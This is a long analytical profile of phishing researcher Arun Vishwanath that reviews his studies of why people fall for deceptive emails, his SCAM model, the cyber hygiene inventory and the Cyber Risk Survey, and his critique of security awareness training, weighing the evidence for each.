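# Arun Vishwanath: from communication research to the study of phishing and AI-generated deception

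## Early research on technology users and the turn to phishing, to 2013

Arun Vishwanath is a communication scholar who studies why people trust deceptive messages. When he was a guest on its podcast, the law firm Barclay Damon introduced him as a formerly tenured associate professor at the University at Buffalo. He is now chief technology officer of the Avant Research Group, a cybersecurity research and advisory firm in Buffalo, and the author of *The Weakest Link*, an MIT Press book on phishing. His first publications dealt with how people take up a new technology and how they decide to trust a stranger online, rather than with crime.

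That background is relevant to the debate about the misuse of AI. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write and analyse messages. They make it cheap to produce fluent, personal-sounding email in any quantity. How much damage such email does depends partly on what its readers notice, what they skip, and what makes them act. Vishwanath had studied these questions for more than a decade before he joined experiments in which language models wrote the phishing emails.

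Phishing is a deceptive message that tries to make the recipient click a link, open a file or give up information. *Individual processing of phishing emails* (2016) describes the usual sequence, in which a message warns that an account is about to close or offers an unclaimed reward, and links to a web form that mimics a legitimate site. The attacker captures the password the victim types in. In ordinary phishing, an attacker might send the same warning about a well-known bank to a million addresses. Spear phishing is tailored to a particular person or group, such as a warning sent only to the staff of one university under the name of its own IT office. Both are forms of social engineering, which means getting into a system by deceiving a person instead of breaking the technology. On the cybersecurity podcast KBKast in 2022, Vishwanath counted telephone calls, messaging and social media as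 channels for social engineering, along with email.

### Training and first posts

Vishwanath holds a PhD and an MBA. In *Anyone know of published, qualitative studies of trust on e-bay*, Rice asked fellow internet researchers for reading on the auction site. Vishwanath recommended a 2004 paper of his own and signed with both degrees, as an assistant professor in Buffalo's School of Informatics. Vishwanath's (2019) slides for a security webcast, *Instilling Cyber Hygiene Among Users and Creating a Culture of Cyber Safety*, list the same degrees. His published biographies do not name the universities, fields or years. A network engineer shares his name, and library databases sometimes merge their records, so a degree listed under "Arun Vishwanath" may well belong to the engineer.

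Vishwanath was publishing from Buffalo by 2004. By April 2011 he was associate professor of communication and adjunct associate professor of management science and systems there (Donovan, 2011, *Study looks at who gets phished and why*). The adjunct post put him in the same department as H. Raghav Rao, an information systems specialist who became his main partner in the early phishing work. Vishwanath has since left the university, and in TechBullion's *Interview with Dr. Arun Vishwanath, Leading Expert in Cybersecurity and Network Privacy*, he put his time there at close to two decades. One author biography, AbeBooks' *Arun Vishwanath*, also lists a faculty position at Indiana University, without a date or department.

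Vishwanath called himself "a cognitive behavioural scientist by training" on KBKast and a "social scientist" to TechBullion. "Social scientist" is the safer description, since his main post was in a communication department and his early papers appeared in communication and media journals. "Cognitive behavioural scientist" does fit his research. A biography from around 2011, The Portobello Bookshop's *Arun Vishwanath*, gives his subject as the "cognitive, affective, and behavioral determinants of technology adoption". But nothing public shows that he has a degree in cognitive or behavioural science.

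### Adopting a phone, trusting a seller

By the early 2000s many people owned a mobile phone, but some still did not. In *An Examination of the Factors Contributing to Adoption Decisions among Late-Diffused Technology*, Vishwanath and Goldhaber (2003) studied what would lead the holdouts to adopt one. They combined two existing theories into one model and tested it in a survey of late adopters. Diffusion theory, which the sociologist Everett Rogers made famous, explains the spread of an innovation partly by how people perceive it: whether it has an advantage over what they already use, whether it fits their habits and values, how complex it looks, and whether they can see other people benefiting from it. The technology acceptance model, from information systems research, explains the use of a technology by people's beliefs about it, which shape their attitude toward it and, through that attitude,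 their intention to use it.

Respondents' attitude towards adopting a phone was important in predicting whether they expected to get one. That attitude depended on how they perceived the phone, which in turn depended on their surroundings. Owning other media affected how much advantage, compatibility and observability they saw in the phone. Their media use and their contact with "change agents" (people who promote an innovation) affected how complex they thought it was. Age, income and occupation mattered only indirectly. The survey dealt with potential adoption, so it cannot show who went on to buy a phone. Its explanation still depends on what people believe about an object they have not yet used, and a third party can influence such beliefs.

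A year later, Vishwanath (2004) studied eBay in *Manifestations of interpersonal trust in online interaction*, asking whether bidders in different cultures rely equally on a seller's feedback rating, the score left by earlier buyers. Bidders send money to strangers and have little else to judge them by. He compared Canada, France and Germany, which he chose as economically similar but culturally distinct. For each country he took a measure of interpersonal trust from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and from scores that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart published in 1997. He then examined how strongly sellers' ratings were associated with participation in their auctions.

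The effect of the ratings depended on the culture. Where people generally trust one another, bidders took part whatever the seller's rating was. Where trust is low, the rating had a significant effect, and its size seemed to vary with the level of trust and with how much the ratings themselves differed. The evidence for a claim about culture is limited, because the study covered only Canada, France and Germany, which differ in many other ways. The trust scores also describe whole populations, and eBay bidders may not resemble their compatriots. The study does support the narrower but useful conclusion that the same cue can strongly affect one group of users and have little effect on another.

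In a companion study, *Comparing Online Information Effects*, Vishwanath gave participants in Germany, Japan and the United States a standardized website with differing amounts of information. When the information was limited and the decision ambiguous, the Japanese participants changed their behaviour drastically compared with the other two groups. Vishwanath tied this to "uncertainty avoidance", the psychologist Geert Hofstede's term for how uncomfortable a culture is with ambiguity. He called the work exploratory.

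The people in these studies faced a situation close to the one a phishing email creates, although the studies did not concern deception. The holdout, who has never used the phone, and the bidder, who has never met the seller, must each decide from a few signs that stand in for knowledge they lack. A person looking at an email from "the IT office" similarly has a sender's name, a logo and a tone to go on. But the attacker writes nearly everything the recipient of a phishing email sees, whereas an eBay seller's rating comes from earlier buyers, and a dishonest seller has to work to corrupt it.

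### The password email

Vishwanath traces his turn to phishing to a single email. He told TechBullion that around 2009 the university received a message asking all faculty, staff and students to change their logins and passwords. On KBKast he said he went to the IT department to ask who had sent it, but nobody knew, nobody much cared why it had been sent, and nobody found out how many people had complied. He had spent years studying how to get people to do things with technology that they might not otherwise consider, and he saw the sender as "a bad guy trying to do exactly what I was trying to do".

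Both versions are Vishwanath's own recollections, and the date is especially uncertain. On KBKast in 2022 he placed the email "about a decade or so ago", which would mean roughly 2012. In the same answer he said that by November 2014 he had been running simulated attacks for five or six years, and then that he had been studying the subject for almost a decade. In his 2019 slides he claimed to have spent "a decade and a half" on the "people problem" of security, which would go back to the years of the eBay paper. The TechBullion interview also misdates the hack of Sony Pictures by two years. Still, 2009 fits the publications best, because his first phishing study was already forthcoming in April 2011.

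Vishwanath told TechBullion that few people, if any, came to his first conference presentations on phishing, and that a colleague asked why he was wasting time on something that antivirus-type software would soon make obsolete. He recalled that most researchers around him were focused on the promise of Facebook. His complaint is mainly about his own field, communication research, where he says nobody cared. Computer scientists had been publishing experiments on phishing victims since the mid-2000s.

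Vishwanath was still working on diffusion when the phishing study came out. *The Diffusion of Innovations* (Vishwanath and Barnett, 2011), published the same year, collected work by other diffusion scholars, with methods ranging from network analysis to agent-based modelling.

### Who gets phished

In *Why do people get phished* (2011), Vishwanath, Tejaswini Herath, Rui Chen, Jingguo Wang and Rao set out to explain why some recipients of a phishing email are more vulnerable than others. Herath, Chen and Wang had all taken doctorates in management science and systems at Buffalo, so most of the team came from information systems, while Vishwanath brought the communication research. Their model, which they called an integrated information processing model, draws on earlier research into how people process messages and how they deceive one another face to face. It connects a person's habits,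 knowledge and email load with the attention they give to different parts of the email, and then with the likelihood of being phished.

To test it, they studied people whom a real phishing attack had targeted. This strengthened the design, because the email came from an actual criminal and reached them in the ordinary course of their lives. The Spectrum's *Phishing Attempts Linked to Online Activity* reported that the sample consisted of college students, which limits how far the results apply to other groups, such as the staff of an accounts department.

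The main result, which Vishwanath explained in University at Buffalo's *Off the Hook! Who Gets Phished and Why* (2011), was that people process most phishing emails "peripherally" and decide based on simple cues in the text. His later work calls this quick judgment from surface cues heuristic processing, as opposed to systematic processing, which weighs a message's content. Threats and warnings made people think more about the email, but this extra thought used up attention that might have gone to signs of deception. Rao told The Spectrum that these signs were the email's source, grammar and spelling. When an email seemed relevant to them, people focused on its urgency and often ignored these signs.

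Telling users to think harder about their email is therefore incomplete advice. Someone who receives an urgent warning may already be thinking hard about losing their account, rather than about whether the email is genuine.

Email load was the other large influence. People who received a lot of email and had fixed media habits were much more likely to be phished. According to the university's summary, so were people who kept up many online relationships and made many online transactions. (Vishwanath later made habit central to the Suspicion, Cognition, and Automaticity Model, or SCAM.) Computer skills did not protect people, but awareness of phishing helped when combined with healthy email habits. "Experience with technology does not protect you from phishing", Vishwanath told The Spectrum, referring to students who thought they were safe because they had grown up with technology.

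The model explained close to 50 percent of the variance in recipients' susceptibility, which is a good fit for a model of human behaviour. But the team had both refined and validated it on intended victims of an actual attack, so the figure might be lower for another email sent to other people. The study also compared people as they already were, so it can show that heavy email users are more vulnerable, but not whether reducing the amount of email they handle would make them safer.

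Vishwanath recommended spam blockers, separate accounts for banking and for friends, and fixed times for answering personal mail, so that each message would get more attention. These were sensible inferences from the result on email load, but the study had not tested them. Rao advised readers to look for factual and structural mistakes, since most phishing messages contained some. That was good advice in 2011, but it has lost the most value since, because language models make few such mistakes.

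In 2012 the same five researchers, Wang, Herath and colleagues, looked more closely at attention in *Research article phishing susceptibility*. They surveyed 321 members of a public university community in the northeastern United States, all intended victims of the same spear phishing attack, and used the real email as the stimulus. It may have been the password email in Vishwanath's story, though nothing confirms this. Attention to "visceral triggers", the parts of a message that provoke an immediate emotional reaction, made people more likely to respond, while attention to indicators of deception made them less likely to. Knowledge of email scams directly lowered the likelihood of responding and also drew people's attention to the indicators.

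Wang and colleagues had expected that people who put more mental effort into the email would be less likely to respond, but effort made no significant difference. This is consistent with the 2011 result on urgency: what people attend to seems to matter more than how hard they think. The finding needs some caution because the researchers list their measure of cognitive effort among the study's weaknesses, along with the student sample, the single attack and the single round of questions. They also call for research on actual victims, since their own respondents were only targets of the attack.

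### The National Science Foundation grant

In October 2013 the University at Buffalo announced that the US National Science Foundation had given Vishwanath and Rao $320,000 over three years for a larger programme (*NSF grant funds UB communication research into anti-phishing models*, 2013). They were to study how people fall victim to phishing and which tools protect them, with partners including the National Consumers League, an advocacy group. Vishwanath argued that the work was urgent, pointing to that year's attacks on news organisations. In April, intruders had used the Associated Press's Twitter feed to send out a false report of a bombing at the White House.

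The award's abstract, reproduced in the academic database Neurotree, is titled "E-Mail Deception and Visual E-Mail Authentication Services". It gives different dates, 2012 to 2016, so the project may have begun before the university publicised it. The plan was to analyse the design features of phishing emails and study how knowledge and personal involvement affect detection as the emails become more deceptive. The methods were to be content analysis, telephone surveys and quasi-experiments, which compare groups without assigning people to them fully at random.

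Those comparisons were new. Students, consumers and employees of an organisation would use toolbars and email software that check whether a message is authentic, some with training about phishing and some without. The 2011 study had found that people who knew about phishing were safer. The grant paid for a test of whether training people or showing them on-screen warnings would make them safer.

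## Explaining and measuring why users are deceived, 2014 to 2020

For the 2011 study, Vishwanath's team questioned people about a phishing email that a criminal had sent. In later experiments, the researchers sent phishing emails themselves and recorded who fell for them. Gambini (2016), in *Cybersecurity breakthrough is no phish story*, quotes Vishwanath explaining that people in a laboratory know they may be looking at phishing and become far more suspicious than they are at their own desks. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 45 studies of phishing susceptibility and also considered simulated attacks realistic, but noted that each participant supplies little data.

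### Quick and careful reading

Vishwanath's account of what happens between opening an email and clicking starts from the heuristic-systematic model, a theory of how people judge messages that try to persuade them. According to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), the model has become more popular in phishing research than competing theories. A recipient who processes an email heuristically trusts it because it has the right logo, while one who processes it systematically compares the request with what they know and perhaps calls the IT office. Some of Vishwanath's papers use an older theory, the elaboration likelihood model, which calls these the peripheral and central routes, but the difference between the two theories hardly matters for phishing.

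Attackers can design an email to encourage quick reading. In January 2015 Vishwanath and his co-authors presented a simulated attack that used an "information-rich" email, with graphics, a logo and a personal-sounding text that aroused fear and set a deadline. University at Buffalo (2015) reported that the attack succeeded with 68 percent of its targets.

*Individual processing of phishing emails*, by Brynne Harrison, Elena Svetieva and Vishwanath, reports an experiment on 194 communication students. Two weeks after signing up for a study, each student received an email that appeared to come from the university's IT office. Some emails warned that an account would close, while others promised a refund of $1,210, and half of each kind contained typing errors. The link led to a crude login page outside the university's site. Within five hours, 91 students, or 47 percent, had entered their university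 login.

The threat and the refund worked about equally well. Among the 113 students with usable questionnaires, 54 percent remembered the IT office's phone number, but only about 6 percent remembered the sender's Gmail address, a sign that the email was fake. None of the students whose emails contained typing errors noticed them, so Rao's advice to look for mistakes was hard to follow even then.

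Attention to the parts of the email did seem to matter in combination with "elaboration", meaning how far the reader connects those parts with what they already know. Elaboration protected people more strongly when they had also paid attention. The article is inconsistent about which combination is dangerous, giving it as low attention with high elaboration in the abstract but high attention with low elaboration in the discussion. The reported coefficients fit the discussion better.

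The study's weak point is its measure of elaboration. The researchers asked students why they had or had not responded, and counted the words in each answer. By then the students knew the email was fake, so a long answer might reflect embarrassment or a liking for surveys as much as careful thought when they read the email. The researchers checked the word counts against a program that scores text for depth of thinking, but the correlation was only 0.30. Their statistical model also added little, classifying 68.6 percent of respondents correctly when guessing that everyone had been phished would have been right for about 62 percent.

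The researchers gave three reasons for using students: attackers often target them, earlier research had found them especially susceptible, and a uniform group makes it easier to isolate the effect of the message. These are fair reasons for an experiment on mechanisms, but they don't show that employees would respond at the same rate.

Independent work supports the distinction between systematic and heuristic processing. In a study by Bera and Kim, summarised by Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, 556 participants sorted ten emails into phishing and legitimate. Those who reported systematic processing were more accurate, and those who reported heuristic processing were less accurate.

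### Clicking out of habit

In both kinds of processing, the recipient makes some judgement, however hasty. Vishwanath argued that people sometimes click out of habit, without making one. A habit is an automatic response to a familiar trigger, as when someone hears their phone buzz and opens an email before thinking about who sent it. In *Focusing on user habits key to preventing email phishing* (Gambini, 2015), Vishwanath compares information processing to working out what is in an unmarked bottle, a step that someone acting from habit skips.

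He had already linked habitual Facebook use to being deceived on social media. *Examining the Distinct Antecedents of E-Mail Habits* (Vishwanath, 2015) used another simulated attack to compare email habits with cognitive processing as explanations of who became a victim. Systematic processing, or careful reading, reduced susceptibility slightly. Heuristic processing and email habits together increased the likelihood of victimization fourfold, which far outweighed any benefit from systematic processing.

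Email habits stemmed from conscientiousness and emotional stability, two personality traits that change little over time. How people processed the email depended on whether they felt they had enough information to judge it. The same person may therefore process different emails differently, even though their habits stay the same.

The fourfold figure combines the effects of heuristic processing and habit, so it does not isolate the effect of habit alone. It is also a relative increase, so its practical size depends on how many people would have clicked anyway. People act on habit with little awareness, so those with the strongest email habits may not report them accurately.

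Other researchers have found similar effects. In a 2023 study summarised by Hydari and colleagues, Frauenstein, Flowerday and colleagues surveyed 215 social media users in South Africa. Users with risky habits relied more on heuristic processing and less on systematic processing, and were more susceptible to a simulated phishing email. The thesis *A personality-based behavioural model* also found that habit raised susceptibility both directly and through heuristic processing. Its model is so similar to Frauenstein's that the two studies should probably not count as separate confirmations.

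Ayaburi and Andoh-Baidoo, whose work Hydari and colleagues also summarize, distinguished automatic from routine use of technology. In their survey of 432 people who had received a real phishing email, automatic use increased susceptibility, while routine use decreased it. In a second study, with 355 participants, routine use made no significant difference, and automatic use increased susceptibility mainly when the email contained cues about the sender. "Habit" may be too broad a word for what puts people at risk, since some habits are useful. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, mention a security expert who always hovered over the links in an email to check them.

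In 2016, Vishwanath published a paper on smartphones, a likely setting for habitual clicking. The evidence on how phones contribute to deception is divided. The review *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* cites some research in which phones encourage heuristic processing, because small screens favour graphics over text, and other research in which phones strengthen habits without changing how users process information.

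The largest body of relevant data comes from Hydari and colleagues, who analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 employees of a university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next one 20 percent of the time, against 9 percent for those who had not clicked. Clicking may build a habit, or some people may have been more prone to click all along. After statistical adjustment, the researchers attributed between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points of this gap to the earlier click and the training page that followed it. They concluded that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between employees. The lower estimate strongly supports this conclusion, but the upper one weakens it because it would account for about two-thirds of the raw gap.

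This result fits Vishwanath's version of habit theory fairly well. He traced email habits to lasting personality traits, so people with strong habits would differ consistently from their colleagues in such records. But so would people whose jobs require them to open attachments from strangers, and the records contain no measure of email habits that could separate the two groups.

### The Suspicion, Cognition, and Automaticity Model

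Vishwanath, Harrison and Yu Jie Ng brought these ideas together in "Suspicion, Cognition, and Automaticity Model of Phishing Susceptibility", published in *Communication Research* in 2016. According to *Gone Phish N'*, a University at Buffalo magazine feature, Harrison was a doctoral student at Buffalo and Ng was a doctoral student in Singapore. The feature also lists Vishwanath as a 2001 PhD graduate of the university.

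The model, SCAM for short, explains what makes a recipient suspect that a particular email is fake. It starts with cyber risk beliefs, which are a person's beliefs, accurate or not, about how risky particular online actions are. *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a field experiment on phishing that draws on SCAM, explains that experience, knowledge and a sense of one's own competence shape these beliefs. Someone who thinks attachments are harmless has no reason to study one and will process the email heuristically, while someone who thinks they are dangerous is more likely to process it systematically and notice what is wrong with it. Risk beliefs also affect suspicion directly, because a person who regards email as dangerous is warier of any message.

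In the model, habit is a separate influence. People with weak self-regulation, meaning little control over their own use of email, check it repeatedly until the checking becomes automatic. They then open and answer messages with less suspicion, whatever they believe about the risks, and their level of suspicion affects whether they are deceived.

Suppose two employees, Anna and Ben, click the same link in an email about an undelivered parcel. Anna sees the courier's logo, remembers that she has ordered something, and decides that the email is genuine. Ben is clearing his inbox on his phone on the way to a meeting and taps the link out of habit. An hour later, he cannot say who sent the email.

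Anna relied on poor evidence, so it would help her to learn how easily anyone can copy a logo and how to check a sender's address. Ben may already know enough to pass a quiz on this, but he does not apply it when he is emptying his inbox. He needs to change his routine, for instance by reading email at set times and leaving links until he is back at his desk. Warnings on suspicious messages might also help him, but Vishwanath told Gambini that users get used to warnings and soon return to their habits, and suggested varying them so that people keep noticing. An employer that records only that Anna and Ben both clicked would send them on the same course.

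Vishwanath told Gambini that teaching people to recognise a phishing email addresses only one of the reasons they fall for it, which is the practical argument for SCAM. He wanted employers to profile their users, train each one according to the cause of the problem, and even base each person's access to systems on their behaviour. He later developed this idea into the Cyber Risk Survey.

The three researchers tested the model with different types of simulated phishing attacks on people who were not expecting them. Zhuo and colleagues put the study in their middle band for sample size, which is 70 to 1,000 participants per group for simulated attacks. Harrison's experiment on threats and refunds was small by the same scale, with about 49 students for each version of the email. The three researchers used the SCAM attacks to examine why people do or don't become suspicious. They did not compare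 training matched to each person's weakness with a single course for everyone, so the prescription for Anna and Ben is inferred from the model.

Suspicion is also difficult to measure. It may last a second or two, and if a researcher asks about it after the attack, people already know they were attacked and have to reconstruct what they felt before they knew.

Other researchers have found mixed evidence on cyber risk beliefs, which are so far the least settled part of SCAM. In the South African survey, perceived risk had no significant effect on susceptibility. Nor did it in a 2010 experiment by Wright and Marett, also summarised by Hydari and colleagues, in which 32 percent of 299 business students gave away a secret code. Students who were more suspicious of people in general were less likely to give up the code, which fits SCAM's emphasis on suspicion. Zhuo and colleagues point to a more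 direct conflict with SCAM, which predicts that people who think they have probably been phished will be more careful. Wang and co-authors found that such people did worse at detection. The studies measured beliefs in different ways, and a general sense that phishing is dangerous may have less effect than a specific belief about, say, attachments.

More suspicion is not always better, either. In an experiment by Canfield and co-authors that Zhuo and colleagues describe, people who expected worse consequences classified more emails as phishing, including genuine ones. An accounts clerk who distrusted every invoice would be safe from phishing but unable to process the genuine invoices.

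### The cyber hygiene questionnaire

SCAM concerns the moment when an email arrives. Vishwanath's next project dealt with cyber hygiene, security experts' term for what users do the rest of the time to keep their devices, accounts and data safe. The term was popular but vague. *Cyber hygiene practices*, a literature review, found little agreement on which practices are best, and Vishwanath, Neo and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Cyber hygiene* that "no one really knows what it means".

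In slides for a December 2019 webcast, Vishwanath defined cyber hygiene as the security practices that online consumers should follow to protect the safety and integrity of their personal information. He objected to the comparison with personal hygiene, arguing that the body has evolved defences that a computer lacks and that small technical risks can add up. To illustrate the second point, he took four weaknesses of 10 percent each, including an email filter that lets some phishing through and users who open what arrives, and calculated a 34 percent probability of a breach. The illustration is faulty because 34 percent is the chance that at least one of four independent failures occurs, whereas a phishing email must both get past the filter and be opened. The chance that all four failures occur for a single email is 1 in 10,000.

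To turn the definition into a questionnaire, Vishwanath and colleagues developed a first set of questions with the help of experts and a convenience sample of internet users, meaning people who were easy to recruit. They used the answers to refine the set, and then checked statistically that the remaining questions fell into distinct groups. The result was the Cyber Hygiene Inventory, with 18 questions in five dimensions. The slides describe what each dimension covers:

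| Dimension | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Storage and device | Installing updates, scanning for viruses, monitoring processor and network use |
| Authentication and credentials | Two-factor login, storing passwords, replacing default passwords |
| Facebook and social media | Number of connections and how the user verifies them |
| Email and messaging | Checking headers, domain names and typing errors; awareness of spear phishing |
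| Transmission | Being visible on public networks, restricting Bluetooth, checking a site's security certificate |

Users can rate themselves from 0 to 5 on how aware they are of each practice, how much they know about it, whether they have the technical means to do it, and how likely they are to do it. The gaps between these ratings can be more useful than the total. For example, an employee who understands two-factor login but whose software does not offer it does not need a course on it.

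The slides present a 20-question version with a maximum score of 100 and an ideal score of at least 80 to 85. The published inventory has 18 questions, so its maximum on the same scale would be 90, and employers should not apply the slides' threshold to it.

Vishwanath and colleagues found that hygiene scores significantly predicted users' beliefs about their own abilities with technology, how they processed information online, and their online banking behaviour. The link with processing connects the inventory to SCAM. But none of these outcomes is a response to a phishing email, so the results do not show that users with high scores are less likely to click.

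The inventory also depends on people's opinion of their own knowledge. In their phishing experiment, Harrison, Svetieva and Vishwanath had warned that misplaced confidence could make people careless, so they measured what students thought they knew about email separately from what they actually knew about phishing. A study by Wang, Li and Rao, which Hydari and colleagues summarise, suggests that such overconfidence is common. When 600 Americans judged 16 emails each, 80 percent were more confident than their accuracy justified. Some users who give themselves a 5 for checking email headers may therefore never have caught a false header.

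## Public advocacy, consulting and The Weakest Link, 2014 to 2022

In November 2014, hackers broke into Sony Pictures. Vishwanath told KBKast that he knew exactly how they had got in, and that he contacted CNN, offering to explain what they were doing and what would come next. He had until then written mainly for other researchers, but he now began to argue in public that employers were training their staff without finding out why people clicked. He later made the same argument to Congress, to the security industry and in a book.

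### Op-eds, Congress and Black Hat

In *How to fight cybercrime with smarter habits*, published two months after the hack, Vishwanath (2015) called training people to be vigilant "largely ineffective". The article appeared on The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, and the World Economic Forum republished it. As in his research, he blamed habit and false beliefs about risk. His favourite example of such a belief is that nobody can hide malware in a PDF, which people assume because they find they can't edit one. In Barclay Damon's podcast episode *Social Engineering* (2023), he said that about 80 percent of the people he had surveyed around the world thought a PDF was safer than a Word document.

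In the 2015 article, he proposed replacing the habit of clicking with a habit of reporting. He wanted a national clearing house, as easy to reach as 911, whose staff would deal with each threat and publicise how the report had helped. A report can protect people who would never have spotted the email. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) later found support for the idea on a smaller scale in *Phishing in Organizations*, a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company. Employees' reports revealed new phishing campaigns quickly, and people kept reporting throughout the study.

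In June 2015, after hackers had taken personal information on some 4 million current and former federal employees, CNN published *Why the cyberattacks keep coming*, in which Vishwanath (2015) again blamed habit, along with the way people see security at work. He argued that employers seldom judge staff by how safe they are, so staff treat the rules as an obstacle and work around them. He called for compulsory cybersecurity lessons in schools and a single agency for reporting breaches, perhaps modelled on the London police. He also repeated his idea of tying people's access to IT systems to their behaviour.

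That last proposal is the most contentious. A finance director may have the worst email habits and also the greatest need for access to the accounts. If the measure of an employee's habits is wrong, they lose access for no good reason.

Vishwanath took the proposal to Washington in April 2016. Gambini (2016), in *IT security is a people problem, UB cybersecurity expert tells House members*, reports that Vishwanath was one of 30 scientists at an exhibition in a House office building, where he spoke to members of Congress and their staff. The Coalition for National Science Funding hosted the event, so he was not testifying to a committee. Vishwanath argued that one-size-fits-all training fails. His evidence was the theft of federal records, by then known to have affected 21.5 million people, which happened even though many employees at the agency had taken training or were "likely aware" of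 spear phishing. This is weak evidence, because training could prevent nine clicks in ten and still not stop an intruder who needs only one.

He made the same case that summer at Black Hat, a large security conference, in a talk called "Blunting the Phisher's Spear".

In his public writing, Vishwanath supported some forms of training as well as technical defences. His May 2016 article in The Conversation, *Cybersecurity's weakest link*, recommends studying "super detectors", the people who consistently catch simulated attacks, and teaching their methods to others. Some of them might check an email's header, while others set aside time for important messages. His CNN article that March, summarised in the University at Buffalo's *Is 2016 the year of online extortion?* (2016), recommended cyber hygiene training against ransomware. In another CNN article, according to University at Buffalo (2017),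 he urged Donald Trump to support two-factor authentication. This requires a second proof of identity, so a stolen password is not enough to log in, even if the user never noticed that an email was fake.

### From the university to the Avant Research Group

The Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society at Harvard University, named Vishwanath a faculty associate for the 2017–18 academic year. A speaker biography for eCrime 2018, a conference on electronic crime, listed both this role and his Buffalo professorship as current. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) did not include him when it announced its 2019–20 community, so the affiliation lasted one or two academic years. The center's *Alumni* page still describes him as an associate professor at Buffalo, which is out of date.

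He left Buffalo between that 2018 biography and 2022, when KBKast introduced him as the founder and chief technologist of the Avant Research Group. Neither the exact year he left nor the year he started the firm is public. He told Barclay Damon that he preferred the work because academics "can talk and get away with it", while security staff have their jobs on the line.

Barclay Damon called him chief technology officer in August 2023, while its *Keeping Kids Safe Online* (2024) calls him chief technologist, which is probably the same job. Through Avant he advises large companies and government agencies on cybersecurity and consumer protection, and he has described running simulated phishing attacks for clients in North America, Europe and Asia. These accounts do not name the clients or give the size of the firm's staff, so outsiders cannot check the results he reports from this work.

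### The case against awareness training

MIT Press published *The Weakest Link* in 2022. The title repeats an old saying in the security industry, which some scholars think has become a cliché that stops further thought. Vishwanath uses the saying to argue against blaming users. In the book and on the Barclay Damon podcast, he compares phishing victims to drivers on a Buffalo expressway with a bad accident record. Some crashes are the driver's fault, but others are caused by the vehicle or confusing signs, and the causes can't be determined by counting crashes.

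In *Can Better Training Reduce the Success Rate of Phishing Attacks?*, a review for the legal and national security site Lawfare, Cedarbaum (2023) explains that the book deals with two kinds of training. Didactic training teaches people about common phishing techniques. Embedded training sends them a fake phishing email and shows a lesson to those who fall for it. Vishwanath thinks the basic defect of both is that employers record who failed but never diagnose why.

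On KBKast he raised five objections. The most basic is that nobody has defined security awareness or said when a person has enough of it. He said that when he asked trainers whether a fully trained company would be safe, they answered that there would always be a weak link. He also regards training as a product that vendors sell by licence, with each failed test becoming a reason to buy more.

He has also found that some people fail phishing tests every time, however much training they receive. He calls this a "ceiling effect" and told Barclay Damon that it keeps the click rate from falling below about 10 percent. That figure cannot hold everywhere, because the share of people who click depends heavily on the email. Vishwanath himself complains about this, saying that companies have no standard for designing tests. Many copy a recent attack, which their staff may already have heard about,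 and supervisors sometimes warn their teams. He says that when he ran unannounced tests at companies whose usual click-through rate was below 1 percent, 25 percent of staff clicked.

If the account is accurate, the low rate had falsely reassured those companies. But the higher rate does not show that Vishwanath's test was the right one. He said on the same podcast that an attacker who imitates a colleague closely enough will fool almost anyone, so a test can also be too convincing to be informative.

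Other researchers have provided better evidence for this complaint than he did. In 2020 researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed the Phish Scale, which rates a test email by how many signs of phishing it contains and how well its subject fits the recipient's work. In a finance department, an overdue invoice would be hard to detect, while a call for papers on biomedical research would be easy. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) used the scale at an American financial technology firm and found that the click-through rate rose from 7 percent for easy emails to 15 percent for hard ones. A company could therefore roughly halve its click-through rate by switching from hard emails to easy ones, even if its employees had learned nothing.

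His last objection is that a test cannot show why someone clicked, so it would not distinguish Anna from Ben, the two employees in the earlier example. His answer is the Cyber Risk Survey (CRS).

### How the Cyber Risk Survey works

The procedure starts with a test email, which Vishwanath designs with the V-Triad, his framework of three properties that make a deceptive message convincing. Before sending it, the organisation sets a baseline by estimating how difficult the email is. According to Cedarbaum, the estimate comes from either the IT staff who wrote the email or a few users who will not receive the test. They rate from 0 to 10 how suspicious an average user in the organisation would be of the email, and then explain the rating in full sentences.

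The organisation then sends the email, and recipients answer two similar questions about it afterwards. Whoever runs the survey sorts the written answers using SCAM, Vishwanath's model of why people do or don't become suspicious. Mentioning a familiar logo suggests a mental shortcut, while describing PDFs as safe suggests a false belief about risk. Vishwanath began with a much longer questionnaire but decided most organisations would find it too cumbersome.

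Each participant gets a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning higher risk. Vishwanath compares it to a credit score that comes with the reasons for bad credit. The organisation can use the scores to compare people or departments, and can compare the combined scores with the baseline to estimate its overall risk. He recommends surveying people once or twice a year and sending fewer tests than most companies do.

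It is less clear how the ratings become a score. On the Barclay Damon podcast, Vishwanath gave the example of a user who rates a test at 80 when the expected score is 60, a gap of 20 points. If the ratings measure suspicion, this user is warier than expected and should be safer, but on the risk index 80 would mean the opposite. He did not explain the conversion, which an employer would need to know before using the score to restrict anyone's access.

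The remedy should match the diagnosis and need not be a course. Vishwanath gave his most detailed example, from his consulting work, on the podcast. At some companies, the survey identified employees with very poor email habits. Instead of giving them another course, he had them read email only on iPads, away from their main computers. He said that when the next attack came, most of them dealt with it much better, and the risk from the rest was very low.

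The remedy is sensible, but the example is little evidence that the survey works, because he gave no numbers and described no comparison group. He had also argued in his January 2015 article that tablets encourage quick, careless responses. The iPads may therefore have helped mainly by limiting the damage from a click, which would protect any employee, regardless of their survey results.

A deeper problem is that the survey is probably better at finding mistaken beliefs, which people can state, than the habitual, automatic behaviour that Vishwanath considers important. Ben, who clicked out of habit, could not remember who had sent the email. Asked to explain his suspicion in full sentences, he might guess, or write what a careful person would write. People may also answer less honestly once they know that they could lose access because of a bad score.

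The book also includes a 25-question version of the cyber hygiene questionnaire. In his 2019 slides, Vishwanath had recommended checking a website's security certificate, but in the book he doubts the value of this check because most phishing sites now have certificates too.

### Does training work?

On KBKast, Vishwanath said that "every academic study" had shown that awareness training does not work or that any effect is very short-lived. The book supports this with only two studies from the 2000s and a later meta-analysis that considered four more on the effects of training over time, according to Cedarbaum.

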